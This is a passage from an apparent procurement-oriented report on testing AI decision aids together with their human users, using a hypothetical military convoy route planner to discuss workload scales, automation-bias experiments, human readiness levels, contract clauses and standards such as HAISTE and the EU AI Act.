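The best-known workload scale is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, how poorly they think they performed, effort and frustration. An evaluator can average the six ratings. In the original method, people also compare the six in all 15 possible pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose each one becomes its weight.

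Suppose a logistician with twelve convoys waiting gives these answers, which are illustrative.

| What the logistician rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Time pressure | 85 | 4 | 340 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Poor performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Frustration | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The plain average is 50 (300 ÷ 6), and the weighted score is 72 (1,080 ÷ 15). If a contract set the limit at 60 without naming the scoring method, the same shift would pass on the plain average and fail on the weighted score. The plain average is lower partly because it includes physical demand, which is minimal in desk work and doesn't show whether the logistician can cope.

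Researchers have proposed cut-offs for an excessive workload score but disagree about them. A rating depends on what the person compares the task with, so a veteran and a newcomer may give the same shift different scores. People can also be wrong about their own state. Cardosi and colleagues cite research in which air traffic controllers who only monitored traffic were less aware of it than controllers who actively managed it, although they judged their awareness to be the same.

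A maximum score would also fail to catch workload that is too low. If the planner cut the average score from 50 to 20, it would easily meet the limit, even if the score fell because logisticians had stopped checking routes. Workload scores can be interpreted only alongside a measure of how well people did the work.

The FAA's 2016 rule on testing with representative users requires a comparison instead of a universal cut-off. New automation must not compromise performance or increase workload. The same logisticians could rate a shift with the old system and a shift with the planner, which would largely cancel out differences in how each person uses the scale. The comparison is less helpful if the old system already overloaded them.

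Workload also affects how reliable an aid needs to be. Woroch and Zingale describe an experiment in which people with no air traffic experience rerouted aircraft with help from a decision tool. Unreliability had little effect when the workload was light, but performance was worst when the tool was unreliable and the workload was heavy. Under heavy workload, people did better if they had learned beforehand when the tool was more and less reliable. A minimum reliability that is safe in quiet periods may therefore be too low during an offensive.

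### Setting the limit on the actual task

With a fixed number, two evaluators can reach the same verdict, the developer knows the target before writing any code, and a small office doesn't have to pay for an experiment. A buyer who has no number may end up arguing about whether the planner is "adequate". Chaikin's history of the early military standards shows that figures based largely on judgement can serve well for decades.

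But those figures mostly concerned hands and eyes, which vary much less from job to job than the value of advice does. MIL-STD-1472 sets letter height as a visual angle so that the limit holds at any viewing distance. Reliability has no comparable unit that would let one limit hold across jobs. Comparing the aid's accuracy with the unaided person's comes closest, but it can miss an aid's value. In the dots experiment, an AI no more accurate than the people it advised raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points.

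A test on the actual task is usually the sensible way to set the limit. Suppose 20 logisticians review a mix of safe and unsafe routes, first by hand and then with versions of the planner altered to miss more or fewer of the unsafe ones. Every version wrongly flags 10% of the safe routes. The results might look like this (the figures are again illustrative).

| Share of unsafe routes the planner flags | Share the logisticians stop |
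|---|---|
| No planner | 78% |
| 60% | 70% |
| 75% | 77% |
| 90% | 88% |
| 97% | 93% |

A line between the middle results reaches 78% where the planner flags about 76% of unsafe routes. Putting 76% in the contract would be a mistake, because the estimate comes from one small test and is uncertain, as the wide intervals around the 65% and 70% figures show. The buyer could require 90%, the lowest level tested at which people clearly did better. The test should also measure the time logisticians take and count the safe routes they wrongly refuse, since someone who refused every route would stop all the unsafe ones.

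The planner's own score cannot replace this test. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people worked with an aid sensitive enough to be right about 93% of the time if it made both kinds of error equally often. People still performed poorly with the aid, and pairs of people made much better use of each other's judgements. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, less reliable automation made people worse at accepting good advice when the display gave a moderate amount of information about the advice, but not when it gave a lot. With the fuller display, people were also somewhat worse at rejecting bad advice when the automation was more reliable. A limit set with one display may therefore not hold after a redesign.

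A limit should also state its conditions. Liu (2026) argues in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* that a score for how well people cope with failing AI means little unless it is reported with five things. For the planner, these would be the critical task (stopping unsafe routes), how well logisticians did it before the AI got worse, how the AI got worse, how long the testers watched, and what they recorded about how people used the advice.

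Buyers can use Liu's method to measure how well people maintain their performance when an AI suddenly gets worse, such as after a bad update. As an illustration, suppose logisticians normally stop 80% of unsafe routes, and in the four weeks after the update they stop 48%, 64%, 72% and 80%. Those rates are 60%, 80%, 90% and 100% of normal, so on average they preserved 82.5% of their normal performance. The contract could set minimums for both that average and the worst week. Liu would also have testers report how much the AI helps when it works properly, because people who ignore all its advice will look unaffected when it gets worse.

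Tests like these take logisticians away from their jobs, and an office buying a minor tool may not be able to justify one. It could still use a published figure as a trigger for a trial, not as a pass mark. A planner that scored below 70% would have to show a benefit in a trial with logisticians before anyone used it, and one that scored above 70% would still have to meet separate limits for missed unsafe routes and false warnings.

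## Testing people and AI together

Trials with real users need careful design, and most testing of AI systems leaves users out. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, argue that testers have focused on how well the technology itself performs and neglected how it fits with its operators, even though that fit can change the result.

### What separate tests miss

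The planner's developer can test the software alone by running it on 1,000 past convoys and counting the good routes. A usability team can test the screen alone by timing logisticians as they find a bridge's load rating. The planner might get 900 routes right, and the logisticians might find the rating in four seconds (both figures are illustrative). These are good results, but the usability team told the logisticians to look for the rating. On a real shift, a logistician with eleven other convoys waiting has to decide whether to check the rating when a route looks plausible, and neither test includes that decision.

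Early tests of the interface alone are still worthwhile. *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management* (Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich, 2026) describes a screen mock-up for a fighter pilot who leads several drones. An AI would monitor the mission and offer new plans when risk or resources went out of bounds, and the pilot would choose one or adapt it. German Air Force pilots reviewed the mock-up in a workshop. They liked the icons and progress bars that summarise each plan, but disliked a text schedule and asked for a map instead. They also wanted an efficient way to give the AI new constraints, such as a no-fly zone.

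A designer can use all of that, and a workshop is a cheap way to get it before anyone writes the software. But nobody flew a mission with the mock-up, so the workshop could not show how often a pilot would choose a bad plan whose bars were all white. The bars stay white or grey while a plan is within its limits.

### Nurses with accurate and misleading predictions

In June 2025 Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, of Ohio State University, published an experiment that measured people's judgement when the AI was wrong. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past patients and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Good judgement meant giving high ratings to the emergency patients and low ratings to the others.

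Every case came with a chart of vital signs and laboratory results. In one condition, participants saw only the chart. In the others, they also saw an AI's percentage estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53 to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The fall can exceed 100% because the researchers measured it against how well unaided participants told emergency patients from the rest. If unaided participants rated emergencies at 7 on average and other patients at 4 (illustrative figures), a 100% fall would erase the three-point difference, taking an emergency patient's rating down to 4, the same as a routine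 case.

The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses without AI found easy. When nurses saw its misleading predictions for these patients, they misjudged the patients too, instead of correcting the algorithm's errors as a buyer might expect them to.

Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. Rayo said the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away", even though the chart with the contradicting evidence was on the screen the whole time. This gives less reason to expect that logisticians will catch a bad route if the planner prints each load rating on the map. That design may still be the best one available, but the buyer has to test it.

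The experiment included only twelve licensed nurses, too few to show how experienced staff would do, although the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience. Participants rated their concern but did not treat anyone. The researchers promote their own method, Joint Activity Testing, so they have an interest in showing that ordinary tests fall short. But most of their laboratory's earlier studies had 20 to 30 participants, and a fall of this size among 462 people is hard to attribute to chance. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) lists the two minimum requirements the researchers draw from the experiment, which are to evaluate people and AI together and to do so with AI performance that ranges from strong to weak.

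### When the pair beats the person

A calculation with made-up figures shows why both requirements matter. Logisticians working alone plan 80% of convoys successfully. They succeed in 95% of cases when an AI planner proposes a good route, and in 40% when it proposes a bad one. If the planner proposes a good route in a share *p* of cases, the pair succeeds in 95*p* + 40(1 − *p*) per cent of them. The pair therefore beats logisticians working alone only if *p* is above 40 ÷ 55, or about 73%.

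The same result follows from gains and losses. A right planner adds 15 percentage points and a wrong one takes away 40.

| Convoys in 1,000 for which the planner is right | Extra successes when it is right | Extra failures when it is wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 90 | 160 | −70 |
| 727 | 109 | 109 | 0 |
| 900 | 135 | 40 | +95 |
| 980 | 147 | 8 | +139 |

When the planner is right in 900 cases, the average success rate rises from 80% to 89.5%. A buyer who saw only the average would miss the 40 failed convoys that the logisticians would have planned well by themselves. Extra successes and extra failures shouldn't count equally if the successes mostly save fuel and the failures mostly put trucks on weak bridges. If an extra failure is three times as bad as an extra success is good, the planner has to be right in 89% of cases to break even, and if it is ten times as bad, in 96%.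 The 73% needed when they count equally is close to the 70% rule for decision aids only because of the figures chosen here.

The calculation assumes that logisticians working alone do equally well on the convoys the planner gets right and those it gets wrong, but the nurse experiment suggests otherwise. If they would succeed alone with 95% of the convoys the planner gets wrong, a planner that is right about 900 routes causes 55 extra failures instead of 40, even if the overall averages stay the same. A tester can discover this only by having people work the same cases without the planner.

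The break-even point also depends on how well people recover when the planner is wrong. If a better display raised their success with a wrong planner from 40% to 60%, the planner would need to be right in only 57% of cases to break even. For a planner that is right in 90% of cases, the display would improve the pair's performance as much as raising the planner's accuracy to nearly 94%, and it may cost the developer less.

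### Cadets, pilots and AI advice

If nurses follow a misleading number so readily, a military buyer will want to know whether training protects people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by three features, such as the shape of the tail, and practised on five examples. They then classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their minds. The advice was right or wrong at random.

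Five of the ten aircraft were easier, and participants could check the advice against a guide. On these five, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9%. These percentages are out of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong. In a separate analysis of the trials in which the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, and estimated rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

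That is encouraging, but the two groups are not closely comparable. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. In the practice round, the public classified only 52% of the aircraft correctly, about the rate expected by chance, compared with 77% for the cadets. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to someone else's, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove that difference. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training helped but accept that they cannot prove it.

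They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which is probably misleading. They describe the analysis as covering trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But it includes 516 cadet trials, nearly all of the roughly 524 easier trials with AI advice that the whole experiment should have produced (236 cadets × 5 aircraft × 4 of the 9 conditions). The count therefore seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. If so, many of the "rejections" came from cadets who were right the first time and had nothing to change.

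Rejecting good advice can be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian. A test therefore has to count both the good advice people reject and the bad advice they follow, and define each kind of mistake carefully.

Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, had people fly a simulated Rafale fighter on a mission that combined striking ground targets, refuelling in the air and avoiding missiles. Participants flew it with no help, with an autopilot they could switch on, and with an AI whose recommendations to take over altitude and heading they could accept or refuse.

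| Help available | Average performance | Strikes missed | Workload, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 33% | 14.4 |
| Autopilot | 81% | 12.5% | 13.4 |
| AI recommendations | 89% | 8% | 12.6 |

The gains look large, but this was a pilot study, and the paper doesn't give the number of participants. It lists the AI session last in both rounds of flights. If everyone flew in that order, practice with the same mission would explain part of the improvement. Paul and colleagues also don't report any flights in which the AI recommended the wrong thing. A trial of the route planner with the same design would produce the 95% figure but not the 40% figure.

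### The proposed standard for human-AI testing

No published standard yet tells a buyer how to run such a trial. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society is trying to write one, under the name Human-AI Systems Test & Evaluation, or HAISTE. It formed a working group in October 2024 and posted the proposal on 4 August 2025. The group then had 12 members from the US Department of Defense, industry and universities, some of them from outside the United States. HFES wants testers to examine three things:

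1. how the AI behaves, and whether people can work with it to accomplish their goals
2. whether people notice when the AI is inaccurate and respond properly
3. how people's own performance changes when the AI is present, in ways that may have unintended consequences

The usual acceptance test for the route planner covers part of item 1. The flood story belongs under item 3 because logisticians who no longer draw routes by hand may stop learning where the last turning point is.

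HAISTE covers AI of any technical type, high-risk and low-risk uses, work and leisure, deliberate misinformation and fraud, and people affected by a fully autonomous system they don't use. HFES leaves out legal compliance, privacy, software security and wider ethical questions such as AI's effect on jobs. It also leaves out checking the AI by itself, so a buyer who used HAISTE would still need the developer's test on 1,000 past convoys.

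The planned contents of the HFES document include scenario writing, testbeds, measures, training and ways to define the conditions in which an AI is meant to operate. HFES expects testing to start early in development and continue after release as the AI changes. It describes the document as industry guidance, so developers would have to follow it only if a contract required it.

Organisations had until 4 September 2025 to apply to contribute to the draft. HFES does not appear to have published the standard by late 2026, so the buyer of a planner can borrow the outline but has no published standard to cite. A related effort by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is further along in that NIST has released a draft framework for evaluating AI systems and took comments on it until 6 October 2026.

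### A trial of the route planner

Under any of these schemes, the buyer has to decide who takes part, which cases they see, what to compare and what to measure. The numbers in this trial are again invented.

The buyer recruits 24 logisticians from the units that will use the planner, leaving out anyone who helped design it. They get only the training that later users will get. Recruiting just veterans would be a mistake, because Morey, Rayo and Woods report that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's errors.

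The cases are 40 past convoys for which engineers have established a good route. The planner's proposals are right for 24, slightly wrong for 8 and badly wrong for 8. A slightly wrong route might waste an hour or leave a thin fuel margin, and a badly wrong one might cross a bridge that cannot bear the trucks. The test needs slight errors because people may find them harder to notice. The buyer picks the errors from the planner's real failures where possible, since made-up errors may be easier to spot.

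The buyer divides 40 convoys into two matched sets of 20. Half the logisticians plan set A by hand and set B with the planner, and the other half do the reverse, so nobody sees the same convoy twice and the buyer can compare both methods on every convoy. Half of each group starts by hand, so that practice doesn't favour either method. If the unit already uses older planning software, the comparison should be with that software instead of pencil and map.

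Success here means that the approved plan would have delivered the supplies safely and with enough fuel. The results might be:

| Planner's proposal | Share of trial cases | Share of an ordinary month | Success by hand | Success with the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 90% | 78% | 95% |
| Slightly wrong | 20% | 7% | 80% | 75% |
| Badly wrong | 20% | 3% | 86% | 40% |
| **Average over the trial** | | | 80% | 80% |
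| **Average over an ordinary month** | | | 78% | 92% |

The trial average shows no benefit from the planner only because the buyer put so many errors in the trial. Weighting each row by how often it occurs in an ordinary month gives the planner a 14-point lead. Both averages are correct, but neither shows that logisticians approve more than half of the dangerous plans the planner proposes. The report on the trial should therefore give all three rows, and the contract should set a separate minimum for the badly wrong cases.

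That row is also the least certain because it rests on 96 judgements (24 people × 4 cases). The true figure could easily be anywhere from 30% to 50%, and the real range is wider because each person's four answers are probably alike.

Success is the main measure, but the buyer also needs to know how people reached it. The trial should report the share of wrong routes shown to logisticians that they accepted, and the share of right routes that they refused. Kahn and colleagues asked people for an answer before showing them the AI's, which makes changes of mind easy to count. But the planner shows its route first, and reversing that order in the trial would measure a different and probably safer way of working, since early advice tends to bias people. It's better to keep the real order and use the hand-planned convoys to judge what people would have done alone.

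Workload ratings after each set of convoys and the time people took help explain a low success rate. If logisticians were slow and exhausted, the screen may be poorly designed, or they may have had too many convoys.

Asking people whether the planner helped cannot replace this testing. AI Frontiers describes a 2025 experiment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, in which software developers with access to AI tools took 19% longer on their tasks but believed they had been 20% faster. Tools have changed a great deal since, but logisticians could misjudge their own speed in the same way.

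The trial report could follow the five questions in *SPHERE*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues' reporting card for evaluations of human-AI systems. The questions cover what the evaluators tested, how, with whom and when, and how they validated the evaluation. A later buyer could then see that a good score came from, say, a test with 24 logisticians in dry weather.

After an update, somebody has to repeat at least part of the test. The developer can run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 convoys and list the routes that differ. If 60 differ, the buyer can build a shorter trial from those. If the update also changed the screen, people may respond differently to every route, so the full trial is safer.

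Repeating the test later can exaggerate the planner's benefit. After two years with the planner, logisticians may have forgotten how to plan by hand. Their unaided score would then fall, and the planner would appear to help more than it did at first. The buyer should keep the original unaided results and compare new results against those too.

### Human readiness levels

Programme managers do not have time to read every trial report, and many already use a one-number summary for technology. NASA created technology readiness levels in the 1970s, which run from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a system ready for use). Human readiness levels apply the same scale to the human side of a system. HFES publishes them as ANSI/HFES 400, which the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved in September 2021, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2022). HFES proposed limited changes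 in December 2023 after an ANSI audit.

A system's levels on the two scales are meant to rise together. In an example from Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards*, engineers at level 4 of the technology scale check components in a laboratory, while specialists at level 4 of the human scale do comparable work on people's part in the system, using modelling, tests of single tasks and comparisons of possible designs. According to *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)*, a system reaches level 9, the top of the human scale, when people have used it successfully in operations across the whole range of intended conditions, "with systematic monitoring of human system performance".

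If a route planner runs reliably on real convoy data but its developer has only tried individual screens with a few logisticians, its technology level might be 7 and its human level 4. A manager who knew nothing about cognitive work could see from those two numbers that the project had a problem. The trial described above, done with the finished software and real users, would be evidence for the upper levels.

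The US military adopted the scale on 1 August 2025. In the Department of Defense's announcement, *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025), Chris DeLuca, the Pentagon's director of specialty engineering, said the department previously could not quantify how mature a programme's human systems integration was. The announcement's examples are mostly about weight, layout and software that soldiers can use without memorising what the buttons do. The Johns Hopkins laboratory describes an Army technology that was not ready for its users because of incomplete task analyses, poor usability and no requirement that a person be able to carry it. These problems are real, but an AI planner could be light, well laid out and easy to learn and still lead people onto the bridge.

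In 2022, the National Academies committee on human-AI teaming treated human readiness levels as a measure of maturity in human systems integration. They do not measure how well a person and an AI perform together, so a high level does not show that anyone tested the pair with wrong advice. Handley (2025), in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)*, points out that the standard defines the levels but gives no process for producing the supporting data, and relies on an organisation's existing policies. Two developers could therefore claim the same level on very different evidence. A buyer who asks for level 8 should also specify which trial must support it and ask for the results from cases where the AI's advice was badly wrong. HAISTE might eventually close this gap, because HFES plans to organise its tests by readiness level.

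### Cost, short trials and artificial cases

Morey, Rayo and Woods admit that their kind of testing is slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on stored cases, and that it takes expertise to plan. They are writing software and a step-by-step guide to make it easier. Testing the route planner would mostly take up the logisticians' time. If a convoy takes 45 minutes to plan by hand, each logistician would need 15 hours to plan 20 of them, and all 24 would together spend more than 50 working days on the trial, which a unit at war may not be able to spare.

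A much smaller trial can still find a serious problem. If logisticians approve badly wrong routes 60% of the time, six of them who see four such routes each will almost certainly approve several. The trial would be too small to tell 60% from 45%, but that hardly matters while the developer can still redesign the screen cheaply. *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to ensure safety in automation* estimates that changes may cost 100 to 1,000 times as much in late phases as at the concept stage. That range is too wide to budget with, but nobody seriously disputes that late changes cost more. It makes sense to run a small trial on an early version and the full trial before the planner enters service.

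The length of the trial is harder to fix. Kahn and colleagues' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and each nurse or student saw ten patients. People don't form habits in that time, or in a three-day trial of the planner. The survey also could not measure the errors people make when a machine fails to flag a problem. A trial of the planner can, for example by including an overdue convoy that the planner does not flag.

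Filling a trial with errors also distorts its results. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. In the trial above, the planner is wrong 40% of the time, so the logisticians will soon learn to check it. In service it is wrong 10% of the time and badly wrong 3% of the time, so they may check it less. The 40% success rate on badly wrong routes could therefore overstate how well they would do in service.

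The buyer can reduce the problem by starting with a long run of good routes and putting the bad ones near the end, though that takes more hours. Real stakes might also make people more careful than they are in a trial, and nobody can say in advance which effect is stronger. The buyer can keep logs after the planner enters service to help find out.

Any trial will miss some failures, and Morey, Rayo and Woods warn against patching each one that is found, because a patch fixes only that case and may introduce new faults. If the trial shows logisticians sending trucks over the condemned bridge, the developer could correct that bridge's rating in an hour. A change that helps logisticians notice any doubtful rating would take longer to design and would need another trial, but it might also help with bad ratings that nobody has found yet.

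## Making the guidance binding in contracts and standards

To oblige the planner's developer to run a well-designed trial, the buyer has to require it in the contract, decide which parts of the cited standards apply, order the documents that will show the work, and check them at a fixed point in the project. If the buyer misses one of these steps, the developer may be able to ignore the requirement without breaking the contract.

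### From a citation to a signature

Two process standards cover most of this topic. SAE International's *Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023), known as SAE 6906A, sets out how contractors on US military projects plan and carry out human systems integration. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Human Factors Engineering Requirements* (2016), or HF-STD-004a, sets out the human factors work of FAA suppliers and uses "must" for requirements, where the Pentagon uses "shall".

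The buyer cites the standard in the statement of work, the part of a contract that describes the job. The FAA advises giving the standard's title, number and date. The date matters because, under SAE 6906A, a project should use the latest version of the supporting standards unless the contract names a revision. If the contract gave no date and the Pentagon replaced MIL-STD-1472H halfway through the planner's development, the buyer and the developer could disagree about which edition applied, after the developer had set its price based on the old one.

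The buyer then tailors the standard to the contract. An appendix to the 113-page SAE 6906A numbers every "shall" statement, so a buyer can list the requirements to keep or drop by number. The FAA also lets the supplier propose changes to the agency's design standard, paragraph by paragraph, in a human factors programme plan. Suppliers know their products, but they have an interest in dropping the expensive paragraphs. The buyer can spot this because the plan must give the effort for each task in person-months, and a budget of half a person-month for analysing critical tasks is a warning sign.

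The buyer orders the resulting documents using data item descriptions, which specify a document's content and format. HF-STD-004a comes with 13 of these, including one for a critical task analysis and one for a heuristic evaluation. It also refers to a description for a cognitive task analysis report, but lists it under staffing and training, where a software buyer might not look. The Pentagon approved a description for a human systems integration plan in 2007 and one for a progress report in 2011, according to *SAE International G-45 HSI Committee Process Standards at HSI and Domain Levels* (Stohr and Merriman, 2025). Stohr chairs the committee that wrote SAE 6906, and Merriman advises it.

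The FAA requires nine kinds of review to cover human factors, from the first requirements review to the last check before production. The supplier's specialist must keep records that trace each requirement from the analysis to the design and the test that verified it. In the overdue convoy example, the records would link the interview notes to an alert on the map and to a test with a late convoy. If a record were missing, the reviewer would see where somebody dropped the finding.

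Before the system enters service, the specialist writes a closeout report. The report *must* identify any issues that still need resolving, but confirming that the supplier has closed them all is only a *should*. A supplier could therefore report a dangerous problem, leave it unsolved and still comply. As another safeguard, one of the FAA's own human factors experts has to sign off the human factors items on the checklist for the final decision to put a system into service.

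Pentagon policy also requires human systems integration, but the joint committee that steers it has no authority or resources of its own, according to *Updates on Human Systems Integration Governance and Responsibilities for Department of Defense* (DeLuca, 2024). Other problems DeLuca lists are decision-makers who don't appreciate the work and self-described experts who lack proper training. The absence of trained experts from a project matters because a contract clause has little effect if nobody on the buyer's side can read the report and reject it.

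### Design criteria, analyses or test results

A committee that wanted to extend the standards to cognitive work could write design criteria, require certain analyses, or require a test result. The table compares these options using invented requirements for the planner.

| | Design criterion | Required analysis | Required test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The map shows the survey date of every bridge | The developer interviews logisticians about hard cases before drawing screens | In a trial, logisticians correct at least 70% of badly wrong routes |
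| What an inspector checks | The screen | The interview notes and the design changes that followed | The trial's cases, participants and results |
| What makes it out of date | A new kind of interface | Very little | The next software update |
| How to comply on paper only | Add a feature that nobody notices | Do the interviews after finishing the design | Use easy cases, or repeat the trial until it succeeds |

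Most of the general requirements by McDermott and colleagues are design criteria, as are several recommendations in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership*, including one that AI used where it could do harm should revert to a safe state when it fails. New criteria in MIL-STD-1472 would apply to many contracts, because the process standard MIL-STD-46855A already requires designs to meet the applicable ones. The Department of Defense also applies the process standard's requirements to off-the-shelf products, so a developer selling the military a commercial planner would still have to meet them.

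The Pentagon may soon have a chance to add such criteria, since Stohr and Merriman's committee plans to help it revise both documents. But the Pentagon revises MIL-STD-1472 so rarely that a badly chosen criterion could stay in force for a long time. Vague criteria are also easy to satisfy on paper, as Astro's self-audit showed.

The SAE committee has preferred to require analyses and other activities. After SAE 6906, it wrote process standards for staffing, living conditions and crew protection. It chose these subjects by checking which branches of human systems integration had no process standard. The committee counted human factors engineering as covered because it had MIL-STD-46855. By checking only whether each branch had a standard, the committee could not find that MIL-STD-46855 contained little on how people judge a machine's advice.

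A requirement to analyse the work stays useful for a long time, because the findings of a good interview about a flooded road, for example, do not depend on the software. But such requirements can be vague. In its foreword to MIL-STD-46855A, the Department of Defense acknowledges "a lack of detail", which it attributes to covering every service and a wide range of products without being too restrictive. A developer can also do the analysis too late to affect the design. HF-STD-004a therefore requires studies early enough to change it, and an inspector can check the timing by comparing the date of the interviews with the date of the first screen drawings. The standard also requires the supplier to analyse the flow of information without assuming any particular software or level of human involvement.

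HFES favours test results for safety-critical AI, as do Morey, Rayo and Woods. In its submission, HFES recommends that developers show that operators can detect the AI's deficiencies and safely take control in time to avoid an accident, even when they are distracted or their vigilance is low. The FAA already requires suppliers to test normal, emergency and degraded modes with representative users. But a planner that proposes crossing a condemned bridge because of a wrong load rating is working normally, so a supplier could meet the FAA's rule without showing logisticians bad advice. The buyer has to require tests with bad advice separately.

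A poor product can pass a trial by luck. If the planner has a 20% chance of passing a small trial this way, a developer who runs four independent trials has a 59% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.8⁴) and could submit only that one. The contract should therefore require the developer to report every trial and use new cases each time.

A general standard could require suppliers to test people with both right and wrong advice, and specify how, while leaving the pass mark to the buyer. Testers would still need the analysis to see what a hard case looks like, and inspectors would still need a few design criteria they can check in minutes, such as whether users can correct the machine's information. If a buyer could afford only one of the three, the test result would protect logisticians best, but it would come late and would not show the developer what to fix.

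### How long a standard takes

ANSI approves a standard only if the organisation that developed it followed certain rules. Anyone with a direct interest may take part. The voting group must be balanced, which for safety standards traditionally means that no category, such as manufacturers, holds more than a third of the seats. The organisation must publish the draft for public comment, try to resolve objections and hear appeals. It can collect votes in a committee or by canvass, which means sending the draft to a list of interested people and organisations to vote on.

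Balanced membership would matter in a group drafting a rule on human-AI testing. A group of mostly AI developers would probably prefer a duty to analyse, which they could always meet, to a trial that their product might fail. But finding enough logisticians, pilots and nurses who can spare time to read drafts is slow.

SAE works under its own committee procedures, and the history of SAE 6906 shows how long a standard can take. In 2006, Merriman and specialists from the armed services considered a military standard for human systems integration but found the task too daunting. A Pentagon working group revived the idea in 2013, and the Pentagon selected the SAE committee in March 2016. More than 100 defence practitioners took part. SAE published the standard in February 2019, and the Pentagon adopted it in September 2021 as its preferred way of contracting for human systems integration work.

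Writing the standard took 35 months and adoption took another 31, so faster drafting would have shortened only about half of the process. At an illustrative rate of one release every three months, the planner's developer would have released 22 versions in those 66 months. ChatGPT came out just over a year after the Pentagon adopted the standard. SAE revised the text in December 2023, but as of May 2025 the committee had not submitted the revision to the Pentagon for adoption.

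### Does ergonomics lag too far behind?

De Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, see slow committees as only part of the problem. They think their whole discipline is falling behind AI and that new regulations show activity but not necessarily impact. They describe a cycle in which companies introduce a technology, ergonomists point out what went wrong and help write safety documents, and the profession then cites those documents as proof of its influence.

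They add that people often ignore standards and that standards are expensive. For example, one part of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German institute's edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, sells for at least €105.20.

De Winter and Eisma's best example of the lag is Tesla's driving software, which switched to a single neural network at the start of 2024. By the end of that year the system had covered billions of kilometres, but they knew of effectively no ergonomics article analysing it. They also found that papers at a leading robotics conference rarely cited ergonomics research, though many were about people working with robots. One product and one conference are a small sample. This evidence shows that engineers are building these systems without help from ergonomics, not that its findings are wrong.

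Criticism of the field's concepts matters to someone writing a contract. Researchers don't agree on whether workload is one thing or several, or whether there is a best level of it. Measures of situation awareness, meaning how well a person grasps what is going on, correlate with task performance at 0.26 on average, so they account for about 7% of the variation in performance (0.26²). Logisticians' awareness scores would therefore be a poor guide to whether they stop bad truck routes, and a contract would do better to set requirements for the routes themselves.

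Most of the ergonomists who replied to the pair disagreed, pointing to the field's effect on safety and productivity and its growth in China, Latin America and Africa. Two others, Walker and Greening, thought the criticism had not gone far enough.

For standards, a more useful reply is that rules about functions outlast rules about products. The FAA's advice about drawing an aid's "rules network" has dated, but its rule that automation must report its own failures still applies. That rule also came long before the Uber accident, so it does not fit the cycle de Winter and Eisma describe.

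They concede the importance of a principle from 1953, that people respond better to signals when the controls match them. They also asked a 2025 Google model to rate pictures of nine instrument dials from a 1949 study, and its ratings correlated strongly with the errors and reading times of the 176 people originally tested. They acknowledge that the model may have seen the study in training. If the method holds up for new designs, a developer could use it to discard poor screens before a trial, which would make testing faster.

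But this reply has limits. Rules about functions often last because they are vague. For example, "automation should be predictable" will never go out of date, and no product will ever fail it. Functions can also change, as they would if the planner began bargaining with other units' planners.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

European law relies less on the buyer. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not protect the logistician. Its oversight rules would apply to a civilian version only if the use counted as high-risk, and a haulage firm's route planner probably would not.

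The Act does not specify how much oversight is enough, and the European Commission has requested standards to fill in the detail. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that some of these standards give a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Following these standards is optional, but providers who don't must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

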